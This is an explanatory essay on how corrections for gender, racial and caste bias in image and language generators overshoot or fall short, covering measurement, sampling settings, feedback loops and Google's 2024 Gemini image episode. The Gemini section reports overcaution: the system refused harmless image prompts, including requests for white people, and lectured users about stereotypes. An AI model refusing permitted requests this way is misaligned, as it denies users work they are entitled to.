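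For a developer who can retrain the model, distribution matching seems better for a fixed set of occupations, and random draws seem better when the target depends on how the model is used. Adding pictures makes the most sense when the generator can't portray a group well even on request, since the other methods mostly change the mix of what it can already portray.

### What generators showed in 2025 and 2026

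Recent generators still have large imbalances, but not all in the same direction. For *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People*, Balestri (2026) made 3,200 pictures with the versions available in late January 2026 of two commercial systems, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Image and OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5. The four prompts asked only for a photorealistic person, in slightly different words.

| Prompt | Women, Gemini (%) | Women, GPT Image (%) |
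|---|---|---|
| "A human being" | 86.5 | 0.8 |
| "A person" | 99.0 | 36.2 |
| "An individual" | 89.8 | 8.0 |
| "Someone" | 99.5 | 72.5 |
| All four | 93.7 | 29.4 |

Relative to parity, women were overrepresented by 44 points in Gemini's pictures and underrepresented by 21 points in GPT Image's. The same extra pictures of women would therefore move GPT Image towards parity and Gemini further from it.

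Both systems mostly depicted people whom a classifier labelled as White, about 96 percent in Gemini's pictures and 97 percent in GPT Image's. The classifier found no Black or Asian people in Gemini's 1,600 pictures, although Gemini's measured skin tones were darker on average than GPT Image's. Balestri suggests that make-up on the women's faces accounts for part of that difference.

The study can't show what caused these patterns because it was done without access to either company's training process. In a separate study, *Evaluating and comparing gender bias across four text-to-image models*, Hammad and Sowah (2025) found that DALL-E favoured women, and they suggest that OpenAI's changes to users' prompts may be the reason.

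Openly available models mostly still show too few women. *Newer Is Not Fairer* compares four versions of Stable Diffusion on 20 occupations, with 2,000 pictures from each. On average, women's share was 27 percentage points below the US workforce figure in version 1.5, 28 in version 2.1, 31 in SDXL and 20 in version 3 Medium.

The averages hide some movement in both directions. Women are 82 percent of US social workers but were only 22 percent of those in version 2.1's pictures. In version 3 Medium's pictures they were 55 percent, close to parity but still 27 points below the workforce. For pilots, the newest version was the most skewed of the four, with 98 percent men, compared with 91 percent in the workforce.

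*BAFIS* (Klassert, Ulges and Fu, 2026) also found systematic gender and ethnic biases in five generators, including Midjourney 6.1 and FLUX.1-dev. The usual bias measures only partly matched people's judgments of how biased the pictures were.

The results for GPT Image also show how much the share of women in the images can depend on one word in the prompt. A developer who tested only the wording "a person" would find too few women and might add more pictures of women. But for "someone", the model already showed almost three women for every man, so the same correction could make that imbalance worse.

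## Why the output share can miss the target in either direction

A developer can choose a sensible equity target, add data that favours the right group, and still end up well short of the target or well past it. Sometimes the same correction falls short in some occupations and overshoots in others. The examples in this section use made-up numbers unless they name a study.

### How much new data it takes

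Suppose 20 percent of the references to engineers in a text collection are to women. The developer adds new references, 80 percent of them to women, and trains a model on everything together. The amount needed is

new references / old references = (target − old share) / (new share − target).

For a target of 50 percent, this gives 30/30 = 1, so the developer needs as many new references as old ones. If all the new references were to women, the developer would need 0.6 times as many as the old ones, and if only 60 percent were, three times as many. Adding any amount of evenly split text would never bring the share to 50 percent.

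By this arithmetic, correcting a collection of trillions of tokens would take an enormous amount of text, yet Derner and colleagues shifted their models with 5,000 sentences. They could do so because continual pretraining shows the model only the new text, and every update moves the parameters towards it. As a crude approximation, let each update close a fixed fraction r of the gap between the model's share and the new text's share:

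share after n updates = new share − (new share − old share) × (1 − r)ⁿ.

The table shows women's share of engineers when r is 1 percent.

| Updates | New text 80% women | New text only women | New text half women |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| 50 | 44 | 52 | 32 |
| 100 | 58 | 71 | 39 |
| 200 | 72 | 89 | 46 |
| 400 | 79 | 99 | 49 |

Training on either lopsided text moves the model's output share past 50 percent, and the share keeps moving in the same direction with more training. Training on the even text moves the share slowly toward 50 percent but never past it. Doubling the learning rate, which sets the size of each update, roughly halves the number of updates needed for the same shift. The size of the correction therefore depends on the number of updates and the learning rate as well as the number of sentences, so a model trained on the same 5,000 sentences could fall short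 of the target after one pass and exceed it after five.

*The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon* (Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin, 2026) shows how the effects of repeated training accumulate. The researchers trained a small language model on about two million tokens of professional biographies, then for five rounds on biographies that the models had written. In one version, each round continued from the previous round's model, while in the other, each round restarted from the same model. A score for how unevenly the model rates stereotyped phrases about men and women rose from 0.51 to 1.02 when the training accumulated and to 0.66 when it restarted.

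By the later rounds, the two versions were also training on different generated text, so accumulation may not explain the whole difference. The score measures associations, not how often women appear.

### Equal data, unequal outputs

A generator trained on perfectly balanced data can still produce unbalanced output. *RepFair-GAN* (Kenfack, Sabbagh and colleagues, 2022) showed this with generative adversarial networks, an older kind of image model in which two networks compete. The generator makes pictures, the discriminator tries to tell them from real ones, and the generator uses the discriminator's feedback to improve.

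The researchers took photographs of house numbers and darkened half of them. After training on equal numbers of dark and normal photographs, the generator produced dark images 60 percent of the time. In a similar test with handwritten digits on black or white backgrounds, the gap between the groups was about 18 percentage points.

Kenfack and colleagues traced the imbalance to the gradients, which determine how a network's parameters change during training. The gradients for the two groups started out similar in size but drifted apart, and the generator produced more samples from the group with the larger gradients. When they capped the gradients for each group, the gap for the digits fell from about 18 points to 3. The generator failed to learn to draw digits when the cap was very low, and the imbalance returned when it was very high.

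These groups were shades and backgrounds, not people, and Stable Diffusion has no discriminator, so this cause doesn't apply to it. But diffusion models like it can also produce groups in different shares from their training data. In *Deeper Diffusion Models Amplify Bias* (2025), a small model trained on faces that were 58 percent female produced nearly the same share of female faces, while deeper versions tended to exaggerate the majority.

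### Counting the captions that matter

A developer can also count the wrong pictures. Seshadri and colleagues compared Stable Diffusion's pictures of workers with the training pictures for 62 occupations. Against all the captions that named the occupation, the model seemed to amplify the gender imbalance by 12.6 points on average. The figure fell as the captions in the comparison came to resemble the test prompts:

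| Training pictures used for comparison | Apparent amplification (points) |
|---|---|
| All captions naming the occupation | 12.6 |
| Captions that don't state a gender | 8.7 |
| Captions closest in wording to the prompts | 6.8 |
| Both restrictions together | 4.4 |

When the researchers used the training captions as prompts, amplification fell to just 0.7 points. Many of the captions stated the gender, which made the test easy for the model, but excluding those captions raised amplification to only 2.1 points.

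Captions tend to mention gender when it is unexpected. Among the training pictures of mechanics, 68 percent of those showing women had captions that mentioned gender, compared with 30 percent of those showing men. The pictures whose captions don't mention gender therefore include a higher share of men than the full set, and a prompt that just says "mechanic" resembles those captions.

A training set might have 1,000 pictures of engineers. Half have captions that state a gender, and 40 percent of those show women. The other half are captioned only "an engineer", and 10 percent of those show women. Overall, women are 25 percent. If the developer adds 500 pictures captioned "a female engineer", women become 50 percent of the total but are still 10 percent of the pictures captioned "an engineer". Users who type "an engineer" may therefore see little change.

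### One shift for every occupation

Stories about women engineers can teach a model that engineers are often women. They can also teach it that women are common characters in general, which affects nurses and carpenters as much as engineers. In the extreme case, training adds the same amount to the log-odds of a woman in every occupation, where

log-odds = ln(share of women / share of men).

Suppose women are 16 percent of the engineers a model generates, and the developer trains the model until they are 50 percent. This adds 1.66 to the log-odds that a generated engineer is a woman, which multiplies the odds by about 5.3. The table shows what the same shift does elsewhere.

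| Occupation | Women before (%) | Women after adding 1.66 (%) | Shift that would give 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer | 16 | 50 | +1.66 |
| Doctor | 46 | 82 | +0.16 |
| Nurse | 88 | 97 | −1.99 |
| Carpenter | 3 | 14 | +3.48 |

If the target is parity, engineers now meet it exactly, doctors have gone from almost even to mostly women, carpenters are still far short, and nurses have moved further away. The average distance from 50 percent has fallen only from 31 points to 29.

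A developer who looked only at the overall average could do even worse. Adding 0.875 instead of 1.66 would bring the average of the four shares to 50 percent, with women making up 31 percent of engineers, 67 percent of doctors, 95 percent of nurses and 7 percent of carpenters. The average distance from parity would be 31 points, the same as before the adjustment.

Suppose the target is instead to mirror the workforce. If the starting shares already matched those in the workforce, any upward shift would overshoot the target in all four occupations.

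Real training will rarely produce only a shift shared across occupations, because the new text also contains information specific to engineers. How much the effect spills over to other occupations depends on the data, and a developer can find out only by measuring the model's outputs for occupations that the new text never mentions.

### The same request in four Indian states

*How Deep Is Representational Bias in LLMs?* (Seth, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) compares census figures with the characters in more than 7,200 stories that GPT-4 Turbo wrote about births, weddings and deaths in India. The same correction overshot in some cases and fell short in others. This correction was a request in the prompt, but corrections made through training data can miss in the same way.

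The stories were set in Rajasthan, Odisha, Tamil Nadu and Uttar Pradesh. Half the prompts asked the model to mention caste, and the researchers used the other half to study religion. Each prompt came in three versions. The baseline asked for a story without showing the model any earlier ones. The other two showed the model its earlier stories and asked for "another story" or "a different story".

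Indian law sorts disadvantaged communities into three categories, and the researchers call everyone else the General castes. The General castes' share of the baseline birth stories exceeded their share of the population by anywhere from 34 percentage points in Odisha to 54 in Uttar Pradesh.

Asking for "another story" reduced the General castes' share of the stories in all four states. In Rajasthan and Odisha this overcorrected, putting them below their share of the population, but in Tamil Nadu and Uttar Pradesh they were still overrepresented. In Rajasthan, asking for "a different story" brought the birth stories close to the census but pushed the General castes below their population share in the death stories.

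The requests had less effect on religion. Hindus were overrepresented in every state in the baseline stories, and in three of the four states neither request changed their share much. In Odisha, the requests reduced the Hindu share, but it was mainly the share of tribal religions that rose. The share of Muslims, who make up about 14 percent of India's population, changed little.

The wedding stories overshot in a way nobody had asked for. Couples from different caste categories were far more common than in real marriages, and roughly as common as they would be if the model chose each partner's caste separately. With independent choices,

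share of mixed couples = sum over groups of p × (1 − p),

where p is a group's share of the population. For three groups of 30, 45 and 25 percent, that makes about 65 percent of couples mixed. Each group could appear exactly as often as it should, and the couples would still be wrong.

Seth and colleagues suggest that language models have a "winner-take-all" quality, in which a small lead in the training data becomes near-total dominance in the output. They conclude that more diverse training data may not be enough. They argue that plenty of text about Muslims exists online, so a lack of data can't explain why Muslims are absent from the stories.

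Seth and colleagues' argument is plausible but incomplete, because they compared the stories with the census and had no access to the training data. The caption effect that Seshadri and colleagues found could also apply here. If writers usually say when a wedding is Muslim but often leave a Hindu one unlabelled, then the unlabelled Indian weddings in the training text may be overwhelmingly Hindu, and the model could be copying that pattern faithfully. Seth and colleagues also didn't retrain a model, so their doubt about training data is a conjecture. Experiments by Derner and colleagues show that new data can change a model's output substantially.

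### How sampling sharpens a small lead

Winner-take-all behaviour does have one well-understood source. A shift adds to the log-odds, whereas a lower temperature multiplies them. *Improving Diversity in Language Models* (2025) gives the standard formula, which for a single choice between "she" and "he" amounts to

log-odds at temperature t = log-odds at temperature 1 / t.

At a temperature of 0.2, the log-odds are five times as large as at temperature 1. A share of 50 percent stays the same, but 55 percent becomes 73, 60 becomes 88, and 45 becomes 27. A developer who tests at temperature 1 and finds a 55 percent share of women might reasonably be satisfied, but the share would be 73 percent in a product that runs at 0.2.

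*SPAGBias* (2026), a study of which gender models associate with different places, reports that one model gave almost identical probabilities to answers about a man and a woman, and that a low temperature widened the small gap between them. But temperature made little difference to most of the other models in the study.

Lowering the temperature changes the share less in whole stories than it would if gender were a single choice. In *Who Gets Unmasked?* (2026), the language model Qwen2.5-7B made 78.6 percent of its protagonists women at temperature 1 and 79.3 percent at 0.7. For a single choice with the same odds at temperature 1, the share at 0.7 would be about 87 percent. Even when the model always took the most likely next word, the share rose only to 81.7 percent.

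One likely reason is that an average over many prompts hides choices that are already nearly certain. If a model always makes the nurse a woman and the plumber a man, lowering the temperature changes neither. Another is that stories often establish a character's gender through a name. Temperature acts on each name separately, so lowering it favours the most likely names, which may not belong to the more likely gender. Suppose a model gives 10 percent to each of six women's names and 20 percent to each of two men's names. Women are 60 percent of characters at temperature 1 but 43 percent at 0.5, because each man's name is more likely than any one woman's name.

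Raising the temperature is a weak remedy. In *B-score* (2025), GPT-4o chose the digit 7 far more often than other digits, and a temperature of 1.5 only partly evened this out. Its answers varied more when the conversation included its earlier ones. A new chat has no earlier answers, so someone who asks for one story there doesn't get this benefit.

### Guidance in image generators

Image generators have a setting called guidance that can also turn a small lead into a large one. At each step, the model predicts the picture's noise once with the prompt and once without it, then exaggerates the difference:

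guided prediction = prompted prediction + w × (prompted prediction − unprompted prediction).

A higher guidance weight w makes the picture fit the prompt more closely. Roos, Iakovleva and colleagues (2025) explain in *How I Met Your Bias* that high guidance pulls pictures towards the average for the prompt, and the average engineer in the training data is a man.

One experiment used a generator trained on faces in which nearly all the young people were women and nearly all the old people were men. With high guidance, the generator's pictures followed this pattern more closely than the training data did. With low guidance and few noise-removal steps, the pictures followed it less closely than the training data did.

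The guidance setting can have a large effect on the output share in current models. *Stay Fair! Ensuring Group Fairness in Diffusion Models Across Guidance Scales* (2026) measured women's share in 33 occupations at five guidance settings. For FLUX.2, a recent open model, the gap between the highest and lowest share averaged 15.9 percentage points. The paper's method reduced the gap to 8.4 points. A developer who reached parity at one setting could therefore miss it by several points when a user chose another.

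The comparison with temperature breaks down in an important way. Temperature exaggerates the distance from an even split, while guidance exaggerates the distance from what the model draws without a prompt. If guidance acted on finished pictures exactly as its formula implies, then

guided odds = prompted odds × (prompted odds / unprompted odds)^w.

Suppose women are 45 percent of the engineers a model draws without guidance. A lower temperature would reduce that share. Guidance at w = 1 can raise or lower it, depending on the share of women among the people the model draws without a prompt. If that share is 30 percent, the prompt "engineer" makes women more likely, and guidance strengthens this effect, raising the share of women engineers to 61 percent. If it is 60 percent, the share of women engineers falls to 31 percent. Real guidance only approximates these results because it acts at every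 step on a partly finished picture.

The number of denoising steps also affects the output share. Roos and colleagues varied only this setting in Stable Diffusion 2.1 for the prompt "a portrait photo of a lawyer". The share of pictures that fitted the gender stereotype ranged from 94.9 to 98.7 percent, and was higher with more steps. Picture quality stopped improving early on, but the bias kept growing.

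### Corrections on top of corrections

Large developers can correct a model at several stages: filtering the pretraining data, choosing example answers, training on preferences, and writing hidden instructions for the finished product. If different teams handle these stages, each may measure the imbalance in the original model and try to remove all of it.

For the model in which 16 percent of generated engineers are women, one correction of 1.66 in log-odds raises the share to 50 percent. If two more teams each apply the same correction, the share rises to 84 percent and then to 97, even though each team calculated its correction correctly. Smaller corrections can also overshoot, since three of half that size would take the share from 16 percent to 30, then 50, then 70.

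Raza and colleagues' small test hints that corrections can stack up and overshoot. Most of the software engineers DALL-E 3 drew were already women before diversity instructions were added, and the instructions raised the share further. There is little published evidence on stacking because companies seldom describe every stage. In the OLMo models, the share of women rose over post-training as a whole, but nobody has shown that several deliberate corrections caused the rise.

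### When outputs become training data

People publish what models generate, and developers collect it to train new models. A small error can grow in this loop. Suppose each new model learns only from its predecessor's output, and each one samples at a temperature of 0.8, which multiplies the log-odds by 1.25. If a correction leaves women at 55 percent, their share reaches about 65 percent after five generations and 87 percent after ten. If it leaves women at 45 percent, men's share grows to the same levels.

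Taori and Hashimoto found in *Data Feedback Loops* that amplification depends closely on whether a model's outputs behave like samples from its training data. This fits the example, because at temperature 1 the share would have no systematic tendency to rise or fall, though it could still change by chance.

In *Fairness Feedback Loops*, Wyllie, Shumailov and Papernot (2024) trained a series of image generators, each on pictures made by the one before it. On a set of celebrity photographs sorted by gender, the smaller group's share eventually fell to zero. The outcome was hard to predict, however. On another set of faces, the balance between groups held even though the pictures deteriorated badly.

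Mixing in real pictures slowed the decline considerably. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025) also describes adding real data in each round as an effective way to stabilise training. In the invented loop, if half of every training set were original data with 55 percent women, the share of women in the outputs would settle at about 58 percent instead of continuing to rise. The original data keep the outputs close to their own share, so adding them helps only if that share is acceptable.

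Wyllie and colleagues also tried correcting the imbalance inside the loop, an idea from algorithmic reparation. For each training batch, they drew a pool of pictures 25 percent larger than they needed and tried to fill equal quotas from it. This preserved more of the smaller groups but often failed to reach equality because the pool had too few pictures of them. For example, a batch of 100 with four categories needs 25 pictures of each, but if a category makes up 8 percent of a pool of 125, only 10 are available. Selecting the same rare pictures repeatedly also exposed them to more of the generators' accumulated errors.

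Loops can also widen the differences between occupations. In the experiment by Proskurina and colleagues, models had to identify people's professions from their biographies. Over the rounds, the models increasingly did better with female nurses than with male ones, and with male professors than with female ones. The overall score for such gaps rose from 13.2 to 19.4 in one version of the loop.

The researchers describe this as an early warning that appears before a model's general ability declines. Their results only partly support that claim. After one round, the gap had grown while accuracy on a general knowledge test had hardly changed, but by the fifth round accuracy had dropped from 42 to 32 percent. In another version, the gap widened and then shrank again, and by then the model did no better on the test than random guessing.

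### What a careful correction would do

These mechanisms make it unwise to decide in advance how many extra sentences or pictures to add. A developer would do better to measure the output share for each occupation separately in the finished system, at the temperature or guidance setting that users will get. The difference between each share and the target for that context is the shift needed. In the four-occupation example, with parity as the target, that means adding a lot of text about women carpenters and hardly any about women doctors, as well as text about male nurses.

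The developer can add the counterbalancing data in steps. Suppose a short first round of training raises the share of women among generated engineers from 16 to 27 percent. In log-odds, that is a shift of 0.66, or two fifths of the 1.66 needed to reach 50 percent, so about one and a half more rounds of the same size should be enough. If the share of women among doctors shifts by the same amount, it will have risen from 46 to 62 percent, which is already too far. The developer can then add text about male doctors before continuing.

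Each measurement needs enough outputs to be useful. With 400 stories for an occupation, the margin of error is about 5 percentage points, so smaller differences aren't a good basis for deciding when to stop adding counterbalancing data. Distribution-matching fine-tuning automates part of this process, but only for the prompts used in training.

The test prompts should differ from the training prompts in both occupation and wording. Seshadri and colleagues found that Stable Diffusion drew mostly men for "a portrait photo of an attorney" and mostly women for "a photo of an attorney at work". A developer who trained and tested only on portraits would conclude that the model drew too few women as attorneys, and correcting for this would skew the pictures of attorneys at work even further toward women.

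## What counts as overcorrection, and what happened with Google's Gemini images

Overcorrection can mean that a model has overshot its equity target, which can only be judged once the target is stated. If 30 percent of the engineers a model depicts are women, it has overshot a target of matching the US workforce but fallen short of parity. People also use the word for faults unrelated to any target.

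### Four faults with one name

- Overshoot: the output share has passed the equity target.
- Reversed imbalance: the group that the model used to underrepresent is now overrepresented by the same standard. With two genders and parity as the standard, the minority has become the majority.
- Misplaced correction: the model adds diversity where the prompt or the facts had already settled who appears.
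- Opposite stereotype: the model has replaced one fixed portrayal with its reverse.

These invented cases show that each can occur without the others. In the reversed imbalance column, the standard is parity. The 75 percent target in the second row is reparative.

| Case | Overshoot | Reversed imbalance | Misplaced correction | Opposite stereotype |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women go from 5 to 30 percent of engineers; the target is 15 | Yes | No | No | No |
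| Women go from 20 to 70 percent of engineers; the target is 75 | No | Yes | No | No |
| Women stay at 40 percent of politicians; the target is 50, but women now appear among the signers of the Declaration of Independence | No | No | Yes | No |
| Women stay at 50 percent of surgeons, which is the target, but change from always gentle to always ruthless | No | No | No | Yes |

Real cases often combine the faults. Esposito and colleagues aimed for balance and got 61 percent women from Stable Diffusion 1.5, which was both an overshoot and a reversal. The terms also overlap in the literature. *The Factuality Tax of Diversity-Intervened Text-to-Image Generation* (Wan, Wu and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier work that uses "overshooting" for pictures biased against the stereotype, which is closer to a reversal or an opposite stereotype.

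Counting how many people of each group appear in a set of images can miss an opposite stereotype. *IMPLICIT-Bench* (2026), a test of what image generators draw by default, includes a prompt about a woman trying on a dress, and the generators made her thin. The researchers steered one generator, Qwen-Image, away from this default by giving it a short description of the stereotype and its opposite. If a developer steered every such prompt this way, all the women might be large. The pictures would be no more varied than before, and the number of women would be the same.

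### Is a reversed imbalance as bad as the original?

The argument that it is runs as follows:

1. A model that draws mostly male engineers does harm, because it misinforms viewers and gives women less chance of appearing.
2. The amount of harm depends on the size of the gap, whichever group is on the losing side.
3. A model that draws mostly female engineers can have a gap of the same size.
4. So the reversed imbalance is as bad as the original.

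Whether the third premise holds depends on the standard. If the standard is parity, a model that draws 80 percent women is as far off as one that draws 80 percent men. If the standard is a workforce with 15 percent women, the model that draws 80 percent men is off by 5 percentage points and the one that draws 80 percent women is off by 65. Someone who thinks models should mirror the workforce should therefore consider this reversal much worse than the original skew.

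Most of the disagreement is about the second premise. The usual reply is that history and power make the two cases unequal. Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, argue that treating groups as interchangeable ignores past discrimination, which makes it easier to blame present gaps on innate differences. In their view, a false assumption does more harm when it matches a stereotype, so wrongly taking a Muslim for a terrorist is worse than making the same mistake about an atheist. The same reasoning can be applied to generated images. A boy who sees only female engineers in them still meets male engineers in films and at work, while a girl who sees only male engineers in them finds the same pattern nearly everywhere else.

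I find it hard to see how the second premise survives this as a general rule, but the reply has limits of its own.

 

A false belief about who does a job is equally false whichever group it favours, so a group's history of disadvantage doesn't excuse the misinformation. Which group is disadvantaged also varies by occupation. Men are rare in nursing, for example, and a model that shows no male nurses doesn't remedy any disadvantage. Appearing more often doesn't always benefit a group, either. Van der Linden and colleagues found models that made nearly all housekeepers Hispanic, and they count Google's pictures of people of colour as Nazi soldiers among the harms of overrepresentation. History makes those pictures worse, because they show members of groups the Nazis persecuted in Nazi uniforms.

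Reversing a skew in a respected occupation probably does less damage to the standing of the group that loses representation, but it still does some harm and can be less accurate than the original skew.

### The Gemini images of February 2024

At the start of February 2024, Google gave its Gemini chatbot, until then called Bard, the ability to make pictures of people. The feature used Imagen 2, a Google image generator. Within three weeks, users of the social network X were sharing results that made no historical sense.

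Phan's *Black Nazis, Asian Vikings & the white paranoia that haunts generative AI* describes prompts for America's founding fathers, Vikings, the Pope and German soldiers of 1943. The pictures people posted showed almost exclusively Black, Asian, First Nations and other non-white people. A request for the King of England produced a middle-aged white man, an illustration of Charles III, a young Black woman and a young Asian man. People share what surprises them, so these posts show that the errors occurred but not how often.

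Users also complained of refusals. According to *Should We Fear the Woke A.I* (2024), an opinion column in The New York Times, Gemini refused requests for images of groups specified as white but not of other races. It also lectured users about "harmful stereotypes" when they asked for an image in the style of the American illustrator Norman Rockwell, and offered pictures of Lenin but not of Hitler.

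Google stopped Gemini from generating pictures of people on 22 February, according to Android Central's *Google explains what went wrong with Gemini's AI image generation*. The next day Prabhakar Raghavan, the senior vice president whose responsibilities included Google Search, gave the company's explanation in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* (Raghavan, 2024).

Raghavan wrote that Google had tuned the feature to avoid known problems with image generators, and that someone who asks for football players or a person walking a dog may want to see a range of people. Someone who asks for "a white veterinarian with a dog", or for people in a particular historical setting, should get what the prompt describes. Two things had gone wrong:

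- The tuning "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range".
- Over time the model became much more cautious than Google intended, and it refused harmless prompts because it took them for sensitive ones.

The first fault explains the Viking images, and the second explains the refusals. Gizmodo (2024) reported complaints that Gemini refused requests for pictures of white people, along with Raghavan's denial that Google had wanted it to refuse pictures of any group. Excessive caution is a plausible cause of the refusals, but Raghavan did not explain why it would affect requests for white people more than others.

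Gemini resumed generating pictures of people about six months later, using a newer image generator, Imagen 3. According to Google's *New in Gemini*, the feature went first to paying subscribers and business users, in English. Google credited technical improvements, better evaluation sets, "red-teaming" (deliberate attempts to make the system fail) and clear product principles. Google ruled out photorealistic pictures of identifiable people and any pictures of minors, but did not describe how the new version decided when to show a range of people.

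The episode is evidence about tuning and prompt handling, and no public account shows that counterbalancing training data caused it. Raghavan's word "tuned" could mean further training, hidden instructions or both, and he did not mention the makeup of the training pictures. Phan thinks Gemini probably rewrote users' prompts, as OpenAI had done for DALL-E 2 by adding words such as "African" or "Asian", but says that nobody outside Google knows for certain.

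Lessons from the Gemini case may not apply to counterbalancing data. A hidden instruction to vary ethnicity can affect every prompt that mentions people, including "Vikings", while adding pictures of Black engineers to the training data mainly changes what the generator draws for "engineer". The added pictures could also change how it draws Vikings, but it would take an experiment to establish that.

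The historical pictures clearly show one of the four faults, misplaced correction. Whether Gemini also overshot on ordinary prompts is unknown, because Google never published a target share or counts of the people Gemini drew.

### Critics and defenders

Some critics objected only to the historical pictures. An essay in Stratechery, a newsletter about the technology business, accepted Google's sensitivity about bias in pictures of theoretical scenarios but objected that many of these images were about actual history. It quoted George Orwell's *1984* on falsified records. This objection does not apply to correcting for bias in images generated from a generic prompt such as "an engineer".

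The New York Times column goes further and treats the pictures as signs of the model's underlying worldview, using "woke A.I." as a technical description rather than an insult. Its evidence includes text answers. For example, the chatbot made a case for being child-free but would not make one for having a large family. That pattern is harder to explain by a rule about varied pictures. But it concerns political opinions, so it doesn't show why the model depicted Vikings as it did.

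Phan rejects the charge of an anti-white agenda and argues that commentators mistook a brittle fix for a conspiracy. Phan says companies add such fixes to their models because they cannot easily collect enough varied pictures or afford to retrain large models. This explanation fits Google's account well. But a brittle fix can still reflect a judgment about which groups need more visibility, so the explanation works better against the accusation of hostility than against the accusation of one-sidedness.

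Margaret Mitchell, who founded and co-led Google's Ethical AI team before the company fired her, defended AI ethics in TIME. She argues that developers have a duty to work out, before release, how people will use and misuse a system. Historical scenes are an obvious use of an image generator. Gemini applied one approach to every request, so its developers had either not listed the uses or not designed for them. She concludes that the failure was in how AI ethics was applied, not in its aims.

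Mitchell credits the developers with foreseeing that a generator might show too many white people, and guesses that they added a component to produce darker skin tones. They lacked a component to judge whether a user wanted a historical scene or a varied one, and whether the request was ambiguous or malicious.

Raghavan's admission supports her main point, since he named the missing cases himself. She thinks they were missed because people skilled at foreseeing uses had too little power at Google, but she describes this as a guess. Her method also doesn't settle how to handle some prompts. For example, "a medieval king" names a period but no country, so a developer with a list of foreseeable uses would expect the request but still not know whom to draw.

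### Diversity instructions and historical facts

Wan and colleagues built a test called DoFaiR to measure how often diversity instructions lead to historically inaccurate images. They tested DALL-E 3 and Stable Diffusion 2.0, but could not include Gemini because Google had turned off its ability to generate images of people.

GPT-4o listed historical events and groups that took part in them, such as the delegates at a conference. The researchers' software then searched Wikipedia for each group, and GPT-4o used the passages to record which races or genders were present and which was the most common. This gave 600 entries about race and 156 about gender. Two people checked 130 of them and judged about 93 percent of the labels correct.

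Each prompt asked for the faces of representative people from one group of participants. A classifier then sorted the faces into seven racial categories and two genders. Two of the measures are

group accuracy = (groups rightly shown + groups rightly absent) / all groups,

excess diversity = (groups shown − groups in the record) / all groups.

Suppose everyone at an event was White, but the picture shows White, Black and East Asian people. Two of the seven categories are wrong, so group accuracy is 5/7, or 71 percent. Excess diversity is 2/7, or 29 percent.

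The table gives averages for DALL-E 3. The diversity instruction was that anyone could be a member of the group, regardless of gender, skin colour or race.

| Prompt | Race: group accuracy (%) | Race: excess diversity (%) | Gender: group accuracy (%) | Gender: excess diversity (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 64.9 | 19.0 | 78.4 | 5.2 |
| With the diversity instruction | 56.4 | 31.0 | 69.7 | 21.1 |
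| Instruction plus step-by-step reasoning | 62.9 | 23.5 | 71.8 | 22.6 |
| Instruction plus facts from Wikipedia | 69.5 | 14.4 | 79.3 | 0.9 |

The instruction made the pictures less accurate. With the plain prompt, DALL-E 3 already got about 2.5 of the seven racial categories wrong in each picture, and the instruction added about 0.6. Some of the original errors may come from the classifier. Others may come from OpenAI's software, which rewrites prompts before DALL-E 3 draws anything and may have added wording about diversity even to the plain prompts.

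Wan and colleagues' headline figure is a 182 percent increase in excess diversity, the average of a 57 percent rise for race and a 307 percent rise for gender. The gender figure is so large mainly because the starting value was only 5 percent. In percentage points, the rises were about 11 for race and 16 for gender. The paper also reports gender results for DALL-E 3 and Stable Diffusion under a second diversity instruction that are identical to two decimal places on all four measures. This looks like a copying error, and the headline figure depends on these results.

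Increasing diversity often reduced accuracy, but not always. On the race entries, the instructions increased diversity in 55 percent of cases, and accuracy fell in 64 percent of those. In the rest, adding groups did not reduce accuracy, and sometimes improved it by including people who had been wrongly left out.

Asking a language model to reason step by step before writing the image prompt helped with race but hardly with gender. The model's output sometimes correctly stated that only men had taken part but still included a plan for adding women. Supplying facts from Wikipedia worked better and made the pictures more accurate than the plain prompt had. However, the test favours this method because the method searches Wikipedia in the same way as the software that produced the reference answers.

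### When equal treatment gives the wrong answer

Wang and colleagues see the Gemini pictures as one example of a wider lack of what they call "difference awareness", the ability to treat groups differently when there is good reason to. In another example, Gemini recommended the British actor Benedict Cumberbatch for the role of the last emperor of China.

Most fairness tests don't measure overcorrection. Of 37 earlier tests that Wang and colleagues reviewed, 32 rewarded models for treating all groups alike, so the researchers wrote eight new tests with 2,000 multiple-choice questions each. The groups differ in a way that matters in only half of the questions. Four of the tests concern facts, such as whether a synagogue may restrict its search for a director to Reform Jews. The other four concern values, such as who should avoid wearing a Native American war bonnet to a costume party.

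There are two scores:

difference awareness = correct distinctions / questions that call for a distinction,

contextual awareness = correct distinctions / (correct distinctions + distinctions made where none was called for).

Suppose a model makes 600 of the 1,000 distinctions it should, and another 200 that it shouldn't. It scores 0.6 for the share of needed distinctions it made and 0.75 for the share of its distinctions that were correct. Random answers would score about 0.33 on both.

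The researchers tested ten language models in late 2024. GPT-4o and Google's Gemma 2 9B scored at least 0.95 on two popular fairness tests but rarely above 0.75 on the new ones. More capable models had better contextual awareness but no better difference awareness.

Telling three of the larger models to avoid bias lowered difference awareness in nearly every test. A model that had correctly answered that women were overrepresented in an occupation would then answer that neither gender was. This is the Gemini error in text form, in which a general instruction to be fair overrides a fact the model already has. Prompts that encouraged distinctions led the models to draw more of them, including where they shouldn't.

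Readers have to accept the researchers' values to accept the scores on the value questions. In one test, the answer scored as correct favours greater efforts to recruit Black Americans into occupations where they are underrepresented, but an opponent of affirmative action would mark that answer wrong. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this and advise against averaging scores across the eight tests. The factual questions provide better evidence about misplaced correction.

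*Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) suggests that models can often recognize when groups should be treated differently, but fall back on equal treatment because it is the easier rule. In the paper's method, the model first decides whether the situation justifies treating the groups differently, then answers the question. This gave the highest difference awareness in 28 of the 40 combinations of ten models and four value tests, ahead of asking the model to review its answer for bias or showing it worked examples.

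The gain doesn't fully prove the explanation, because a model can score higher on difference awareness alone by drawing more distinctions of any kind. Even when the researchers supplied the right decision about whether to distinguish, the final answers sometimes failed to improve or got worse. Still, an image generator could follow the same order, first checking whether the prompt leaves open who is shown and adding variety only if it does.

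### What hidden prompt revision adds

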